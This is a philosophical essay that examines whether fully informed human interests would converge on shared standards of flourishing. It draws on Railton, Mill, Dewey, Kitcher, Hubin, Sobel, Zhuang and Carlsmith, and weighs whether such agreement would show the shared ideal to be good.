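# Whether informed interests converge on shared standards of flourishing, and whether convergence would show that the shared ideal is good

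## The hope that informed interests lead to shared standards

Ethical naturalism is the view that facts about what is good or right, if there are any, are facts of the kind the sciences study, such as facts about human bodies and minds, societies, and the effects of living in different ways. Some naturalists think people disagree about how to live largely because they know too little and reason badly. They hope that people who pursued their interests with full knowledge and good reasoning would come to share standards of a flourishing life and a decent social order, and that what those standards favour would really be good.

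Convergence appeals to naturalists because they cannot settle a moral dispute by citing a god's commands or moral laws known through pure reason alone. Agreement among well-informed people looks like the next best option. In the sciences, too, people take a result more seriously when investigators who started with very different views all reach it.

A naturalist need not share this hope, though. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong (2016), in *Naturalizing Ethics*, count someone as an ethical naturalist if they justify values and norms without appeal to the supernatural and do not shield moral claims from empirical testing. They are naturalists in this sense, yet they defend pluralistic relativism, roughly the position that more than one morality can be sound. So the hope needs its own argument. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, reports a familiar argument against it, that two people with different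 ultimate values could keep them whatever the evidence, without either reasoning badly. Railton is also a naturalist, and he accepts the conception of reason behind this argument, on which reasoning can show people how to reach their ends but cannot supply those ends. On that conception, if informed people are going to agree, something besides reasoning has to produce the agreement.

### Interests, idealisation and flourishing

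In one sense of "interest", people have an interest in whatever they want. In another, they can want something that is against their interest. An informed interest is an interest in this second sense. It is what someone would want for themselves if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well. If a buyer wants a house but does not know that its cellar floods every spring, her informed interest is to keep looking.

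Idealisation moves from a person's actual wants to informed ones by imagining a version of that person with full information and no faults of reasoning. Railton calls the ordinary person A and the idealised self A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ had to step into A's actual circumstances. He does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because the two are in very different positions. For example, A may badly need more information, while A+ already has all of it. An objective interest, in Railton's vocabulary, consists of the facts about A and his situation that would lead A+ to his answer, and these facts do not depend on A+'s judgement.

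Flourishing means living well as a whole, which is more than staying alive or feeling pleased. A naturalist has to tie this to something observable, and biology makes that less simple than one might expect. Railton argues that even defining flourishing as reproductive success would not yield a narrow idea, because humans could hardly have succeeded at reproducing unless their lives were psychologically bearable, sociable, and full enough to use a wide range of human capacities. He also warns that some people might be so made that rather unappealing things are essential to their flourishing. Idealisation improves a person's information and reasoning, but it does not necessarily make the person nicer.

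All this concerns what is good for one person. Railton has a separate criterion for right and wrong between people, which he calls social rationality. It is based on what would be rationally approved if everyone affected had full information and all their interests counted equally.

### Mill, Dewey and Brandt

John Stuart Mill thought that people who know two pleasures should judge which is more valuable. If all or almost all of them firmly prefer one, even when it brings more discontent, that one is the more valuable. Mill was confident that these competent judges would favour pleasures that use the higher faculties over those that animals can share. If the judges disagree, the majority decides, because he thought there was no other authority to consult.

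Mill's treatment of dissenters is more worrying. Some people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures still sink into the lower. Mill attributes this to weakness of character, or to their having lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they gave them up. No doubt this is sometimes true. But if a theorist may disqualify every dissenter as a judge, the remaining judges are bound to agree, and their agreement is evidence of nothing. Any version of the hope for shared standards needs a way to identify informed people without relying on what they end up preferring.

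John Dewey (1859–1952), the American pragmatist, wanted people to test values as scientists test hypotheses. In *The Construction Of Good* he distinguishes the desired from the desirable, as one might distinguish "eaten" from "edible". Saying that someone has eaten a thing only reports a fact, while judging it edible requires knowing what it does inside a body. Similarly, to call something satisfactory is to predict that it will continue to serve, and the prediction can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of someone who loves ice cream but gets stomach aches, discovers that she cannot digest lactose, and after weighing pills against substitutes comes to want the lactose-free kind. Her new want has survived an inquiry into causes that her old one did not. Dewey also applied this approach to creeds and moral rules. He thought a moral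 law, like a law in physics, is a formula for how to respond under specified conditions, and that people should keep it or change it according to what happens when they act on it.

Dewey wanted people to share a method but left the answers open, so he promised less convergence than the comparison with science suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought there could no more be a single best way of life than a single ideal house for all times and places. He also denied that anyone could have complete information, because circumstances keep changing and imagination keeps adding possibilities. According to Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, he did not infer from his naturalism that there are specifically moral facts to discover, though he did hold that value judgements can be true or false in a pragmatic sense.

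There is also a gap in the analogy. The encyclopedia summarizes a Deweyan value judgement as "try it, you'll like it", but whether that is true depends on who "you" are. Two chemists who measure the melting point of the same sample with good instruments should get the same result, whereas two people can run the same trial, agree about everything that happened, and still differ in whether they liked it.

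In the 1970s, Richard Brandt proposed the version closest to current theories, on which a desire is rational if it would survive full information. Railton counts Brandt's work on "rational desire" among his debts, though he suspects Brandt would find much of the result wrong-headed. Brandt's test applies to one person's desires at a time, without reference to anyone else. It therefore leaves open whether different people's surviving desires would be similar, as the hope for shared standards requires.

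### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the hope rests on this argument:

1. People have informed interests. For each person there is a fact about what they would want for themselves if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well.
2. Learning moves people's actual wants towards their informed interests.
3. The informed interests of different people agree.
4. What they agree on is good.

Each step can fail while the others stand, and the failures look quite different.

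There may be no definite fact about what a person would want under full information. If the order in which she learned things had a lasting effect on what she wanted, "her informed interest" would refer to several things or to nothing, depending on how one ran the procedure. Railton recognizes this difficulty and calls the assumption that order does not matter in the end "a big 'if'".

Or the facts may be definite but out of reach. A person can live a normal life without ever noticing some of her most basic interests, and a culture can teach its members to want what harms them. In that case, people stop learning about their interests and keep wanting what habit and upbringing taught them to want.

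Even if everybody learns what is good for them, they may discover that different things are good for different people. If reasoning does not supply ends, the third step depends entirely on how alike people are. Railton claims only that people's interests will be similar to the extent that they and their situations are similar. He expects the most consensus where people are most alike, for instance in their basic motives, and where ordinary trial and error works well. This is a sensible prediction about food and shelter, but it gives much less reason to hope for agreement on how to arrange a society.

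Even full agreement might leave open whether the shared ideal is good, because people can share a taste or a blind spot. Their agreement might show only that the ideal is optimal, meaning best by some stated measure such as stability or the satisfaction of interests. Kant argued in *The Critique of Practical Reason* that even if all finite rational beings agreed completely about what gives them pleasure and how to get it, this unanimity would be "only contingent" and could not ground a moral law. A naturalist does not have to accept Kant's demand that moral laws hold with necessity, and Dewey plainly rejected it. But the naturalist still has to explain what agreement adds to the case for the ideal, and Railton concedes that, however "good" is defined in natural terms, people can still ask whether what fits the definition really is good.

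Evidence for one step is therefore not necessarily evidence for the next. People often say that we learn from experience what suits us, which supports the second step, and then assume that we will all learn the same thing.

### Ends, standards and terms

"Convergence" is ambiguous as well, and much of the hope's plausibility comes from confusing its meanings. People may come to want the same kinds of things (convergence of ends), judge lives and societies by the same criteria (convergence of standards), or accept the same rules for living together, whatever their ends (convergence of terms).

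Kant gives the classic illustration of how little shared ends can achieve. He rejected the argument of some philosophers that the pursuit of happiness could serve as a universal law because everyone desires happiness. Such a law, he replied, would produce the greatest opposition instead of harmony. He recalled the pledge of King Francis I of France to the Emperor Charles V that he wished for whatever his brother Charles wished for, when both wished for Milan. Kant writes only of opposition, but the two rulers went to war over the city.

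Charles V and Francis I both wanted Milan, but each wanted it for himself, and only one could have it. Neither man lacked information, and a better survey of Milan's revenues would, if anything, have given each of them more reason to fight. When two people want something that both can have, such as an end to a plague, wanting the same thing makes them allies. So we have to know what the shared end is before we can tell whether it is good that people share it.

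People can share standards and still want very different things. A fisherman and a nun might agree that a life goes well when it has friendship and makes full use of a person's abilities, and each might think that the other lives well. Railton similarly thinks that there are perfectly general criteria of moral assessment, and that by those criteria no one kind of life is likely to suit every individual and no one set of norms every society. So the variety of human careers and customs is no objection to convergence on standards. But people who share a standard may not act on it. Hume's "sensible knave" understands justice, benefits from other people's justice, and breaks its rules whenever he gains by it. In Railton's retelling, the knave cheerfully admits that his attitude is unjust and asks what that is to him. He applies the same criterion as his neighbours and gets the same result, but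 does not care about it.

People can agree on rules for living together without agreeing on what is good. Two congregations can each believe the other damned and still accept a rule against burning churches. Such agreement may be enough for a decent social order, but it is far from a common ideal of flourishing.

An example helps distinguish the three. Two villages share a river, and both want to drain a wetland beside it to make new fields. Then they learn that the wetland holds back water in floods and releases it in droughts, and that both villages will have larger harvests if they preserve it than if they drain it. Both now want to preserve it. So far, the example fits the hope. The villagers had an interest they did not know about, learning corrected what they wanted, and they now agree on something both can have.

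Now they have to divide the gain. Many divisions would leave both villages better off than draining would, and they differ only in which village gets more. One village proposes equal shares. The other, which is poorer, thinks need should count. Even if they measure the river for another ten years and agree about every reading, they will still be arguing, because each knows which division suits it. They share an end, and perhaps even a standard if both sincerely want the division to be fair, but they haven't agreed on terms. If they did settle on a rule, an outsider could still wonder whether the division was fair or only one that both could put up with.

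This hope raises two questions. Will the interests of informed people converge, and if so, on ends, standards or terms? And if they do converge, what would that prove about what they converge on?

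## How experience is said to correct wants and social norms

Informed interests would make little difference to how people live if people never came closer to following them. The hope for shared standards therefore depends on some process that moves people's actual wants, and in time their rules, toward those interests. Railton gives the fullest description of such a process. In his account, wants and rules change because the wrong ones cause discomfort. People who want the wrong things tend to feel worse for it, and groups whose interests a society neglects tend to make trouble.

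### Lonnie and the glass of milk

In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, has an upset stomach, and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and often hard to detect from how one feels. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen both his upset stomach and his dehydration.

Lonnie's idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, can see that drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and would even help with his homesickness. He can also see how distasteful Lonnie would find them. If Lonnie-Plus had to take Lonnie's place and have his tastes, he would want to want clear fluids, or at least want to act as if he wanted them.

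Railton calls Lonnie's craving a subjective interest. Lonnie's objective interest lies in the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's wish: the dehydration, how milk affects it, the drinks available, and what Lonnie could learn to like. A thing is good for Lonnie if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest.

Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of Lonnie's body, not because Lonnie-Plus would choose them. The state of the body also explains that choice, which has no effect on the body. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Suppose an ideally informed physicist gives one chance in five to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics of the sample explains her estimate, but her estimate explains nothing about the sample. The account of learning depends on this order of explanation because dehydration, unlike an imaginary person's opinion,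 can make someone ill.

Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, so the difference must lie in how well those wants fitted their interests. Their beliefs about their interests would not explain it, because Lonnie would still feel worse after drinking milk even if he were convinced it was good for him.

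A person who learns that her better-informed self (A+) would not want her to pursue something may still want it. Railton claims only that anyone vividly convinced that her better-informed self would not want it would count that against acting on the desire. He admits that logic may not require this response and that it may be "merely psychological", but naturalists are content to build on psychology. He also allows that A+ might find several quite different sets of wants equally appealing, in which case even one person's good has more than one best form.

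### Learning by trial

Lonnie can find out what suits him without a doctor or an idealised self. He gives in, drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks two bottles. A few hours later his mood is improving, so he buys more, and he wakes up the next morning feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he wants clear drinks when he feels like this and has an aversion to milk, though he may have no idea why.

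In what Railton calls the wants/interests mechanism, people try things, keep the wants that they can satisfy and that turn out well, and lose the others. They don't need to reflect to do this. But they may draw the wrong lesson, or draw the right one without understanding it. Lonnie, for example, might go on believing that one brand of soda has special powers.

The reason to expect such a mechanism is evolutionary. Humans act mainly on wants rather than instincts. If meeting their essential needs had felt no better than failing to meet them, they would not have come to want the right food or the company that keeps them sane, and they would have died out. Railton says this argument has "the same breezy plausibility" as the argument that human eyes should be able to detect objects the size of predators and prey. It shows only that people's wants matched their needs well enough for them to survive.

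Even that much holds best for the conditions in which humans evolved, and Railton warns that old motives can misfire in new circumstances. He gives the example of refined sugar. Consumption rose sharply once large-scale production became possible, and it has kept rising even in societies that recognise the health hazard. Sugar tastes good immediately, but the damage takes years to appear and has many other possible causes, so trial and error will not teach people much. In general, the longer the path from an unmet interest to a bad feeling, the less reliable the mechanism, and wants may end up arbitrarily far from interests.

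Railton extends the mechanism beyond bodily needs with two examples. An undergraduate who thought he was suited to mathematics takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. A worker newly promoted from the shop floor to management finds himself less inclined to respond to grievances than he had wanted managers to be, and his former workmates confide in him less.

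The second example gives reason to doubt convergence. Before his promotion, the man and his workmates wanted the same thing from managers. Now they don't, although nobody has forgotten anything or started to reason badly. His interests changed with his job and his wants followed, as the mechanism predicts. Trial and error fits people's wants to their situations, so it can make those wants diverge as well as converge.

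### From private distress to public unrest

Railton thinks that a moral "ought" can explain events in the same way as an "ought" about building. Suppose a roof collapses after a heavy snowfall, and someone explains that the rafters ought to have been two-by-eights, not two-by-sixes. This explanation works because everyone wants roofs to stay up, there is a fairly definite answer to what keeps them up, and snow eliminates the roofs that fall short. On his account, the moral standard is social rationality, which counts the objective interests of everyone affected equally, and unrest puts pressure on social norms that fall short of it.

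In Railton's account, when a social arrangement heavily discounts a group's interests, the group's members live less satisfactory lives than they might, which creates a potential for unrest. When unrest comes, the group and its allies press for more weight in decisions and in the norms that people teach one another. If they succeed, the norms reflect more of the affected interests than before and so come closer to social rationality. Railton's examples include the rebellions against feudal estates and the movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining.

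The people involved don't have to think in terms of equal interests. According to the social historians Railton cites, long-suffering groups often revolt only when someone threatens a customary entitlement, and they demand the old custom back. Even if their ideas are narrow and conservative, their revolt may help produce a new order that takes more account of their interests.

The potential for unrest may also go unrealised. The group's upbringing may have kept its members from wanting what they need, so that they feel no particular frustration. They may be too scattered or too weak to organise, or face overwhelming repression. Railton expects unrest to emerge when these conditions change, for instance when people have new experiences, gain resources, see the repressive apparatus weaken, or discover that change is possible.

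He considers this social feedback much less reliable than the individual kind, which is plausible. Lonnie gets the stomach ache and also chooses the next drink, but in a society the people who suffer from a rule are often not the ones who can change it.

Railton's criterion of right action presupposes a kind of agreement among informed people. Counting interests equally requires comparing them, and he does not suppose that they all reduce to a single good such as happiness. He instead proposes asking whether it would matter more to me to have this interest satisfied if I were A, or that one if I were B. He assumes that under full information different people would give relatively definite and stable answers, a thesis he calls "rather strong". If they gave different answers, there would be several versions of social rationality, and no single one for unrest to push a society towards.

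### What history is supposed to show

Railton offers three historical patterns as support, with some trepidation. One is what he calls generality. Tribal peoples often have a single word for both their own tribe and humanity, and do not regard outsiders as full people. As bands grew into tribes and tribes into nation-states, moral rules came to cover more people. Much of this happened through conquest, and the conquered had to fight for recognition. He thinks moral theory and public argument now largely reject limiting moral rules to any group smaller than the human species. Here he is referring to the dominant views in universities and the public debates of the most scientifically developed societies, which represent only a select part of humanity.

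Humanization is a change in how people justify norms. People used to trace norms to a god's will, a caste's code of honour, or the order of the cosmos. Today, almost all moral theories and much public argument connect right and wrong with effects on human interests.

The remaining pattern, which Railton calls "patterns of variation", is the most informative because it predicts a difference between norms. Norms should come closest to social rationality where nearly everyone has similar or compatible interests, nearly everyone can harm nearly everyone else, and even people in a small group can easily see how they benefit from restraint. These conditions hold for aggression, theft and promise-breaking, and people have established rules against them early and widely. Where some people can harm others with impunity, or where no solution protects everyone's basic interests, agreement should come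 late and remain shaky. His examples are slavery, authoritarian government, caste, the position of women, and how much anyone owes to strangers.

This prediction fits the record fairly well, but it mainly implies a convergence of terms. People who can all hurt one another have good reason to accept a ban on violence, even if they don't agree about how to live.

Railton thinks it would be silly to suppose that any actual society comes close to social rationality or that history moves steadily towards it. He claims at most an uneven long-run trend, barring outside shocks, towards including the interests of groups that can mobilise at least to some degree, and he expects the reverse in other circumstances. New World plantation slavery, one of the most brutally exclusionary arrangements ever, appeared late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years. He also does not approve of a norm just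 because it emerged from this process. And he expects no single way of life to suit everybody, so the process would not produce one even if it succeeded completely.

A more recent book, *Moral Teleology*, makes the bolder claim that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement. Christopher Brown, a historian of the abolitionist movement, disagrees with that sort of optimism. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he takes the way slavery became unacceptable as a sign that moral progress is far from inevitable. If abolition depended on accidents, it is weak evidence of any general tendency towards moral improvement, even though it is the favourite example of those who defend moral learning.

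### Ethics as a social technology

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) gives a different account of how rules improve, starting from a time before there were any. He calls an animal a psychological altruist if it adjusts its wishes, emotions and intentions to those it perceives in others, without expecting a reward. Chimpanzees and bonobos have enough of this capacity to live in mixed groups, but not enough to do so smoothly. They ignore one another's wishes when a tempting prize appears or when the other belongs to a rival coalition, and then spend much time grooming to restore peace. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures and thinks our ancestors once lived with much the same tension.

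They found a way out when they acquired what Kitcher calls normative guidance. At first this was only the ability to tell oneself "Don't do that!" out of fear of the consequences. Groups later built a more complex conscience by also drawing on awe of ancestors and gods, pride, and feelings of solidarity. The earliest rules probably required sharing and prohibited violence. Kitcher presents much of this as an account of how ethics could have arisen, since the evidence from the Stone Age is too thin to show how it did.

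On this view ethics is a technology. Its original function was to remedy altruism failures, and people make ethical progress when they perform that function better. As with other technologies, solving one problem creates new tasks. Motor transport got people to their destinations faster but also created a need for roads, signals and driving tests. Rules about sharing encouraged people to increase the supply of what they shared, which led to a division of labour, then to trade and special roles, and eventually to the idea that a good life includes developing one's talents.

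Engineers have improved transport for centuries without approaching a perfect transport system, and Kitcher thinks ethics likewise progresses by solving problems, without approaching an ideal. He still thinks moral statements can be true. On his account, a moral statement is true if the corresponding rule entered ethical practice through a progressive change and would survive an indefinite series of further progressive changes. Vague generalisations such as "it is wrong to initiate violence" would probably count as true.

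Other statements might neither pass nor fail, because the functions of ethics can conflict. For example, the original aim of providing for everybody conflicts with the later aim of letting the talented flourish. Kitcher would settle this conflict in favour of an equal chance of a worthwhile life for all, and he argues that rival proposals are incompatible with any workable method of joint discussion. But he accepts that some conflicts may have no resolution, so two traditions could keep making progress for ever without converging. Even very good evidence of moral progress is therefore not by itself evidence of convergence.

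It is also unclear what the original function is. According to *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, a critique of the project, Kitcher equivocates about it. He first describes it as remedying altruism failures in order to avoid their social costs, such as friction and violence. But a society might avoid those costs in other ways. The paper's test case is repressive rule by an elite, which Kitcher refuses to count as progress because it treats only the symptoms. If the function is to keep the peace, a sufficiently efficient tyranny fulfills it. If the function is to respond to everyone's wishes, whether or not anyone makes trouble, then one needs a reason to care about those wishes other than avoiding trouble.

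Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that the kind of long-term moral progress Kitcher needs is likely. Without such progress he could not get the objectivity he wants, because he defines moral truth by what survives progress.

Kitcher's best historical case is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. Woolman's employer told him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave woman, and he did, but felt "afflicted in his mind". Over the following weeks and months he reflected, talked to other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery, and he eventually became a lifelong campaigner against it. Kitcher finds no moral phenomenon that Woolman detected while thousands of his contemporaries did the same things untroubled, nothing comparable to the glowing screen that led Röntgen to discover X-rays. Woolman had a feeling that others did not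 share, and he grew confident in it only through discussion.

Woolman's case does not fit the unrest mechanism well. He was not a slave, and in Kitcher's account no revolt pushes him to act. No slave in his journal comes across as a fully drawn person. Discomfort did start the process, but it was Woolman's own discomfort, and slavery did not obviously damage his interests.

### Whether wrongness explains anything

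*Moral Explanations* lists the claim that slavery ended partly because it was unjust as a standard example of a moral explanation of a historical event. Physicists believe in the proton because it best explains the vapour trail in a cloud chamber. Nicholas Sturgeon argues similarly that moral facts must exist because they explain what people do and think (course notes, Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021). Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of the world.

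The simplest rival explanation appeals to people's beliefs about justice. On this view, abolitionists campaigned against slavery because they thought it unjust, and their campaign would have gone the same way whether or not they were right. Railton replies by describing a society that all its members believe to be just, although it discounts the interests of some of them. Morale falls, people feel alienated, and orders no longer have much effect. All this can happen before anyone changes their mind about justice, and helps explain why they do. Because the change in belief comes late in the process, it cannot explain the earlier stages.

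Another rival explanation is that rebels act because they want land, bread or the vote. Railton considers this superficial, because wants themselves need explaining and objective interests help to explain them. Nor is he troubled that one could in principle describe the same events without the word "interest". Chemists still explain reactions by valence, even though physicists can account for valence in terms of atoms, because it brings order to many facts about how elements combine.

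These replies defend interests well, but Sinclair (2006) argues in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics* that they do not defend wrongness. For example, someone might claim that a society is unstable because its institutions are wrong. On the definition that Sinclair thinks Railton would accept, wrong institutions are those that rational and fully informed people would disapprove of if they counted all interests equally. If wrongness is the disposition to provoke this disapproval, it shows only when people are in that ideal state, just as a glass's fragility shows only when somebody drops it. Hardly anyone has ever been in that state, and the disapproval of so few people would not bring down a regime.

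Perhaps, then, wrongness is the feature of the institutions that would provoke the disapproval. Railton suggests that they provoke it by discounting a group's interests. Sinclair distinguishes several things this could mean. Institutions might leave the interests unsatisfied. That causes unrest, but it is not always wrong, because interests diverge so much that even the best arrangement may disappoint somebody. Or the people in charge might fail to count the interests equally when they decide. This is more plausibly wrong, but it need not cause unrest. Sinclair imagines a rich society whose lawmakers consider only high earners but whose laws happen to satisfy everyone. Requiring both conditions does not help either. People whose needs go unmet will be little consoled to hear that someone considered them, so here too the unmet interests explain the unrest.

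One objection to the last step is that people who lose after a fair hearing are often less angry than people whom nobody asked. But the natural explanation is that people have an interest in being heard, so not being asked also leaves an interest unmet.

The American Civil War illustrates the difficulty. Slavery crushed the interests of the slaves, and some of them rebelled. Southern slaveholders had an interest in keeping people enslaved, and in 1861 their states went to war over it. If everyone counts equally, the slaveholders' interest should give way, but it still moved people to fight. Railton acknowledges in a footnote that the mechanism can push in several directions at once, and that a newly excluded interest creates potential for unrest if its social and material basis remains. So the pressure comes from frustrated interests in general, including those that social rationality would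 frustrate.

Unequal power causes a further problem. Suppose a society equally neglects two groups, dockworkers who can close a port and household servants scattered among ten thousand homes. By the standard of social rationality, both suffer the same wrong. The dockworkers will probably get concessions first, and a theory of bargaining predicts this from what each group can withhold, without any assumption about right or wrong. Railton would expect this too, since being scattered is one of his blocking conditions. But once he has added all those conditions, he predicts much the same thing as the bargaining theorist, that groups gain recognition roughly as they gain strength. Bargaining should approach equal consideration only where the parties are about equally strong. This also explains his third historical pattern, the success of rules against violence, since nearly everyone can hurt nearly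 everyone else.

It is unclear whether evidence could decide between the two accounts. Railton suggests that societies far from social rationality may have other features in common, such as particular ideologies or forms of repression. Wasting people's abilities may make these societies less productive, while extracting more labour at lower cost may make them more productive. Stated this loosely, the suggestion is compatible with almost any economic record. Railton agrees that the theory needs an informative account of when neglected interests lead to which results. He says nobody can know in advance whether there is one, and points to social historians who have supplied some pieces.

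Sinclair does not conclude that Railton has defined rightness badly. A naturalist could require only that rightness sometimes explain moral beliefs, not that it explain social change. For instance, someone might come to think an act right because she has worked out that informed and impartial people would approve of it. I think this position is more defensible, but it gives up much of the mechanism's appeal, because unrest was supposed to move even people who had never done any such reasoning.

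### Those who cannot make trouble

Children do not organise rebellions and people not yet born cannot act, so neither group puts pressure on a society to serve its interests. Railton addresses this problem in a footnote. He says individuals can come to include others within their own interests, as parents do with their children. He compares this to prudence. A woman of thirty saves for her old age because she identifies with her seventy-year-old self, although that later self cannot put pressure on her. Railton says that morality and even prudence would look mysterious without such identification, but adds that he will have little to say about it.

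Something like this must happen, since there are laws to protect children and, in many countries, animals. It also fits Woolman's case better than unrest does. But identification is a different mechanism with different faults. People identify most with those who are near or similar to them, so identification has no particular tendency to make them count everyone equally. It also lacks the correction that made Lonnie's learning credible. Lonnie felt the result of his mistake, but an advocate who misjudges what someone else needs may never find out.

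Animals are a clear example. They feel pain, and each can learn by trial and error what to avoid. But their distress affects a farmer's income only when it reduces what they produce, so a farming method that hurts them without reducing output can last indefinitely. Railton's trend towards generality does not extend beyond humans, and unrest could hardly have extended it to animals.

Kitcher's method represents future people somewhat better. His ideal conversation includes all human beings, present and future, and he asks participants to correct their factual errors and adjust their preferences to what others want. As he says, no such conversation can take place. Real conversations can only bring together people from different backgrounds who try to keep to its standards and have to guess what absent people would say. Children can grow up and complain that the guess was wrong. Future generations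 will be able to complain too, but only after the decisions that shaped their lives have been made.

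## Whether full information would give everyone the same ends

Learning can make people's wants only as similar as their informed interests are. If Lonnie and Tad would want different lives under full information, more trial and error will only make their wants diverge, as promotion did with the worker who became a manager. Their informed interests can agree only if each man has a definite set of them, and several philosophers doubt that either does.

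### The order of learning

The order in which someone learns the facts may affect what they want once they know them all. Suppose a young doctor deciding where to work will eventually learn everything that bears on the choice. If she starts on the wards, grows attached to dying patients, and only later studies the figures on what vaccination does for whole populations, she may read them as someone already devoted to bedside care. If she starts with the figures, she may tour the wards as a future administrator, noting what each bed costs.

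Railton has two replies. The first is that the order may make no difference in the end, though he calls this assumption a big "if". The second is that if similar beliefs tend to bring similar desires, full information should make people's desires more alike, because it would give everyone the same beliefs.

Beliefs can change what people want, even what they want for its own sake. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, gives the example of someone who loves dangerous sports, discovers that they frighten his family, and tries to rid himself of the desire. But the discovery has this effect only because he wants even more strongly not to frighten them. A loner could make the same discovery and keep the desire. Similar beliefs therefore produce similar desires mainly in people whose other desires were already similar.

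Suppose an agent starts with a set of desires D, sheds false beliefs, gains the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly and makes no rational error. Hubin calls any set of desires she could reach in this way an admissible successor of D. Hubin's "underdetermination thesis" is that at least one set of desires has two or more admissible successors, which would mean that idealisation does not always give one answer.

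His reason is that, on the theory he is discussing, correct deliberation includes bringing particular desires under more general ones. Many general desires fit the same particular ones, just as many theories fit any finite set of observations. For example, someone may want to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. She could make her desires more uniform by wanting all berries and no citrus fruit, or by wanting all of both. Nothing outside the procedure makes one result correct, because on this theory correct desires are simply those that correct deliberation produces.

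Hubin thinks the thesis is almost certainly true. It is harmless in the case of fruit, and Railton already allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing. It matters more for the doctor, whose two idealised selves might each think the other had wasted her life.

### Judging lives from the inside

To choose between whole lives, a person would have to know what each is like for the one who lives it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the full-information approach unworkable.

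Some experiences may teach things that nobody could learn from a description, so the idealised self seems to have to live each life. But if she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she cannot experience some of them as the people who live them do. For example, a woman's life on a remote island might go well partly because she has never imagined any other, and someone who remembers ten other lives cannot have that experience.

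Alternatively, the idealised self might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She could then judge each life as the person living it does, but her judgements might contradict one another. For example, she might find the city frantic while living on an island, and the island dull while living in the city. Once she remembers both lives, she must take one side or judge from some further standpoint with its own values.

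Rosati (1995) asks whether people can evaluate the lives open to them only from within the standpoints of those lives, even though it seems that only an evaluation from outside could settle what is really good for them. Sobel suspects that a being without human limits would no longer value things as humans do. He writes that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

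*Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, attributes much of the argument's force to the premise that the idealised judge must never err. People choose between ice cream flavours without perfect precision, and Stephen Campbell argued in a 2006 thesis that a rough ranking of lives, built by comparing two at a time, would also be good enough. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, denied that a judge must adopt the viewpoint of the person living a life to assess it. Murphy suggests that a theory that demanded less information might escape the objection.

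These replies work in Lonnie's case, because he can learn that milk will make him ill without experiencing every possible life. They do less to support convergence. People disagree about how to compare very different lives, such as a life of prayer and a life of travel, and those are the comparisons a rough ranking is most likely to leave open.

### Interests with no further purpose

Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health, so anyone who knows some medicine can work out what Lonnie-Plus would advise. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers things that are good for a person in themselves, using the example of David, who is also miserable in a foreign country. David feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Listening to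 music is intrinsically good for David, though not for everybody. Zhuang asks how an observer could know that David's idealised self would send him to the festival.

Zhuang considers and rejects three answers. If only the idealised David can know, then what is good for David depends on what David finds good, so the analysis is circular. If observers can know because David is already a fan of music, then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If observers can know because David would become a fan once he was fully informed, it is unclear why that should matter to David as he is, since he may feel nothing when he hears music.

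Railton has decent replies. He wanted a person's good to be independent of that person's opinions, and the way David's brain responds to music is not an opinion. An observer's ignorance does not make the analysis circular, since people suffered from dehydration long before anyone understood it. The idealised David has to imagine being in the actual David's place, with the actual David's tastes, so an enthusiasm that only the idealised David could have would not count.

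But the example shows a limit to what information can achieve. Two people could know everything about the festival, and it might still be best for one to go and the other to stay at home. Zhuang also doubts Railton's suggestion that human beings share many of their intrinsic interests, at least if it means that such interests are universal. Zhuang rightly adds that similarity between people explains why observers guess right about Lonnie but is not part of the full-information analysis.

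### Someone has to choose the procedure

Idealisation can also mean many different procedures, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that a person has to choose among them. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether her idealised self must read it. She would call the conversion brainwashing today, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes.

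Requiring full information does not settle such cases. No human head could hold all the information, so Carlsmith imagines an idealised version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of tiny mirror-like machines running computations whose appeal he cannot explain to the original Joe. He warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong, and he wonders whether there is an answer. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, says it is appealing to think that a person's good depends on something in that person, and asks why anyone would otherwise care about it. Full-information theories largely lose this advantage when the idealised self is as strange as galaxy Joe.

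A person's own views about how to reflect may not settle which procedure to use. They may be vague or conflicting, and Carlsmith sees no good reason to give them more authority than her views about what matters. Her idealised self can't settle it either, because one needs a procedure to say who that self is. He concludes that she has to decide for herself how far to trust her hypothetical selves, and that in doing so she partly shapes who she becomes.

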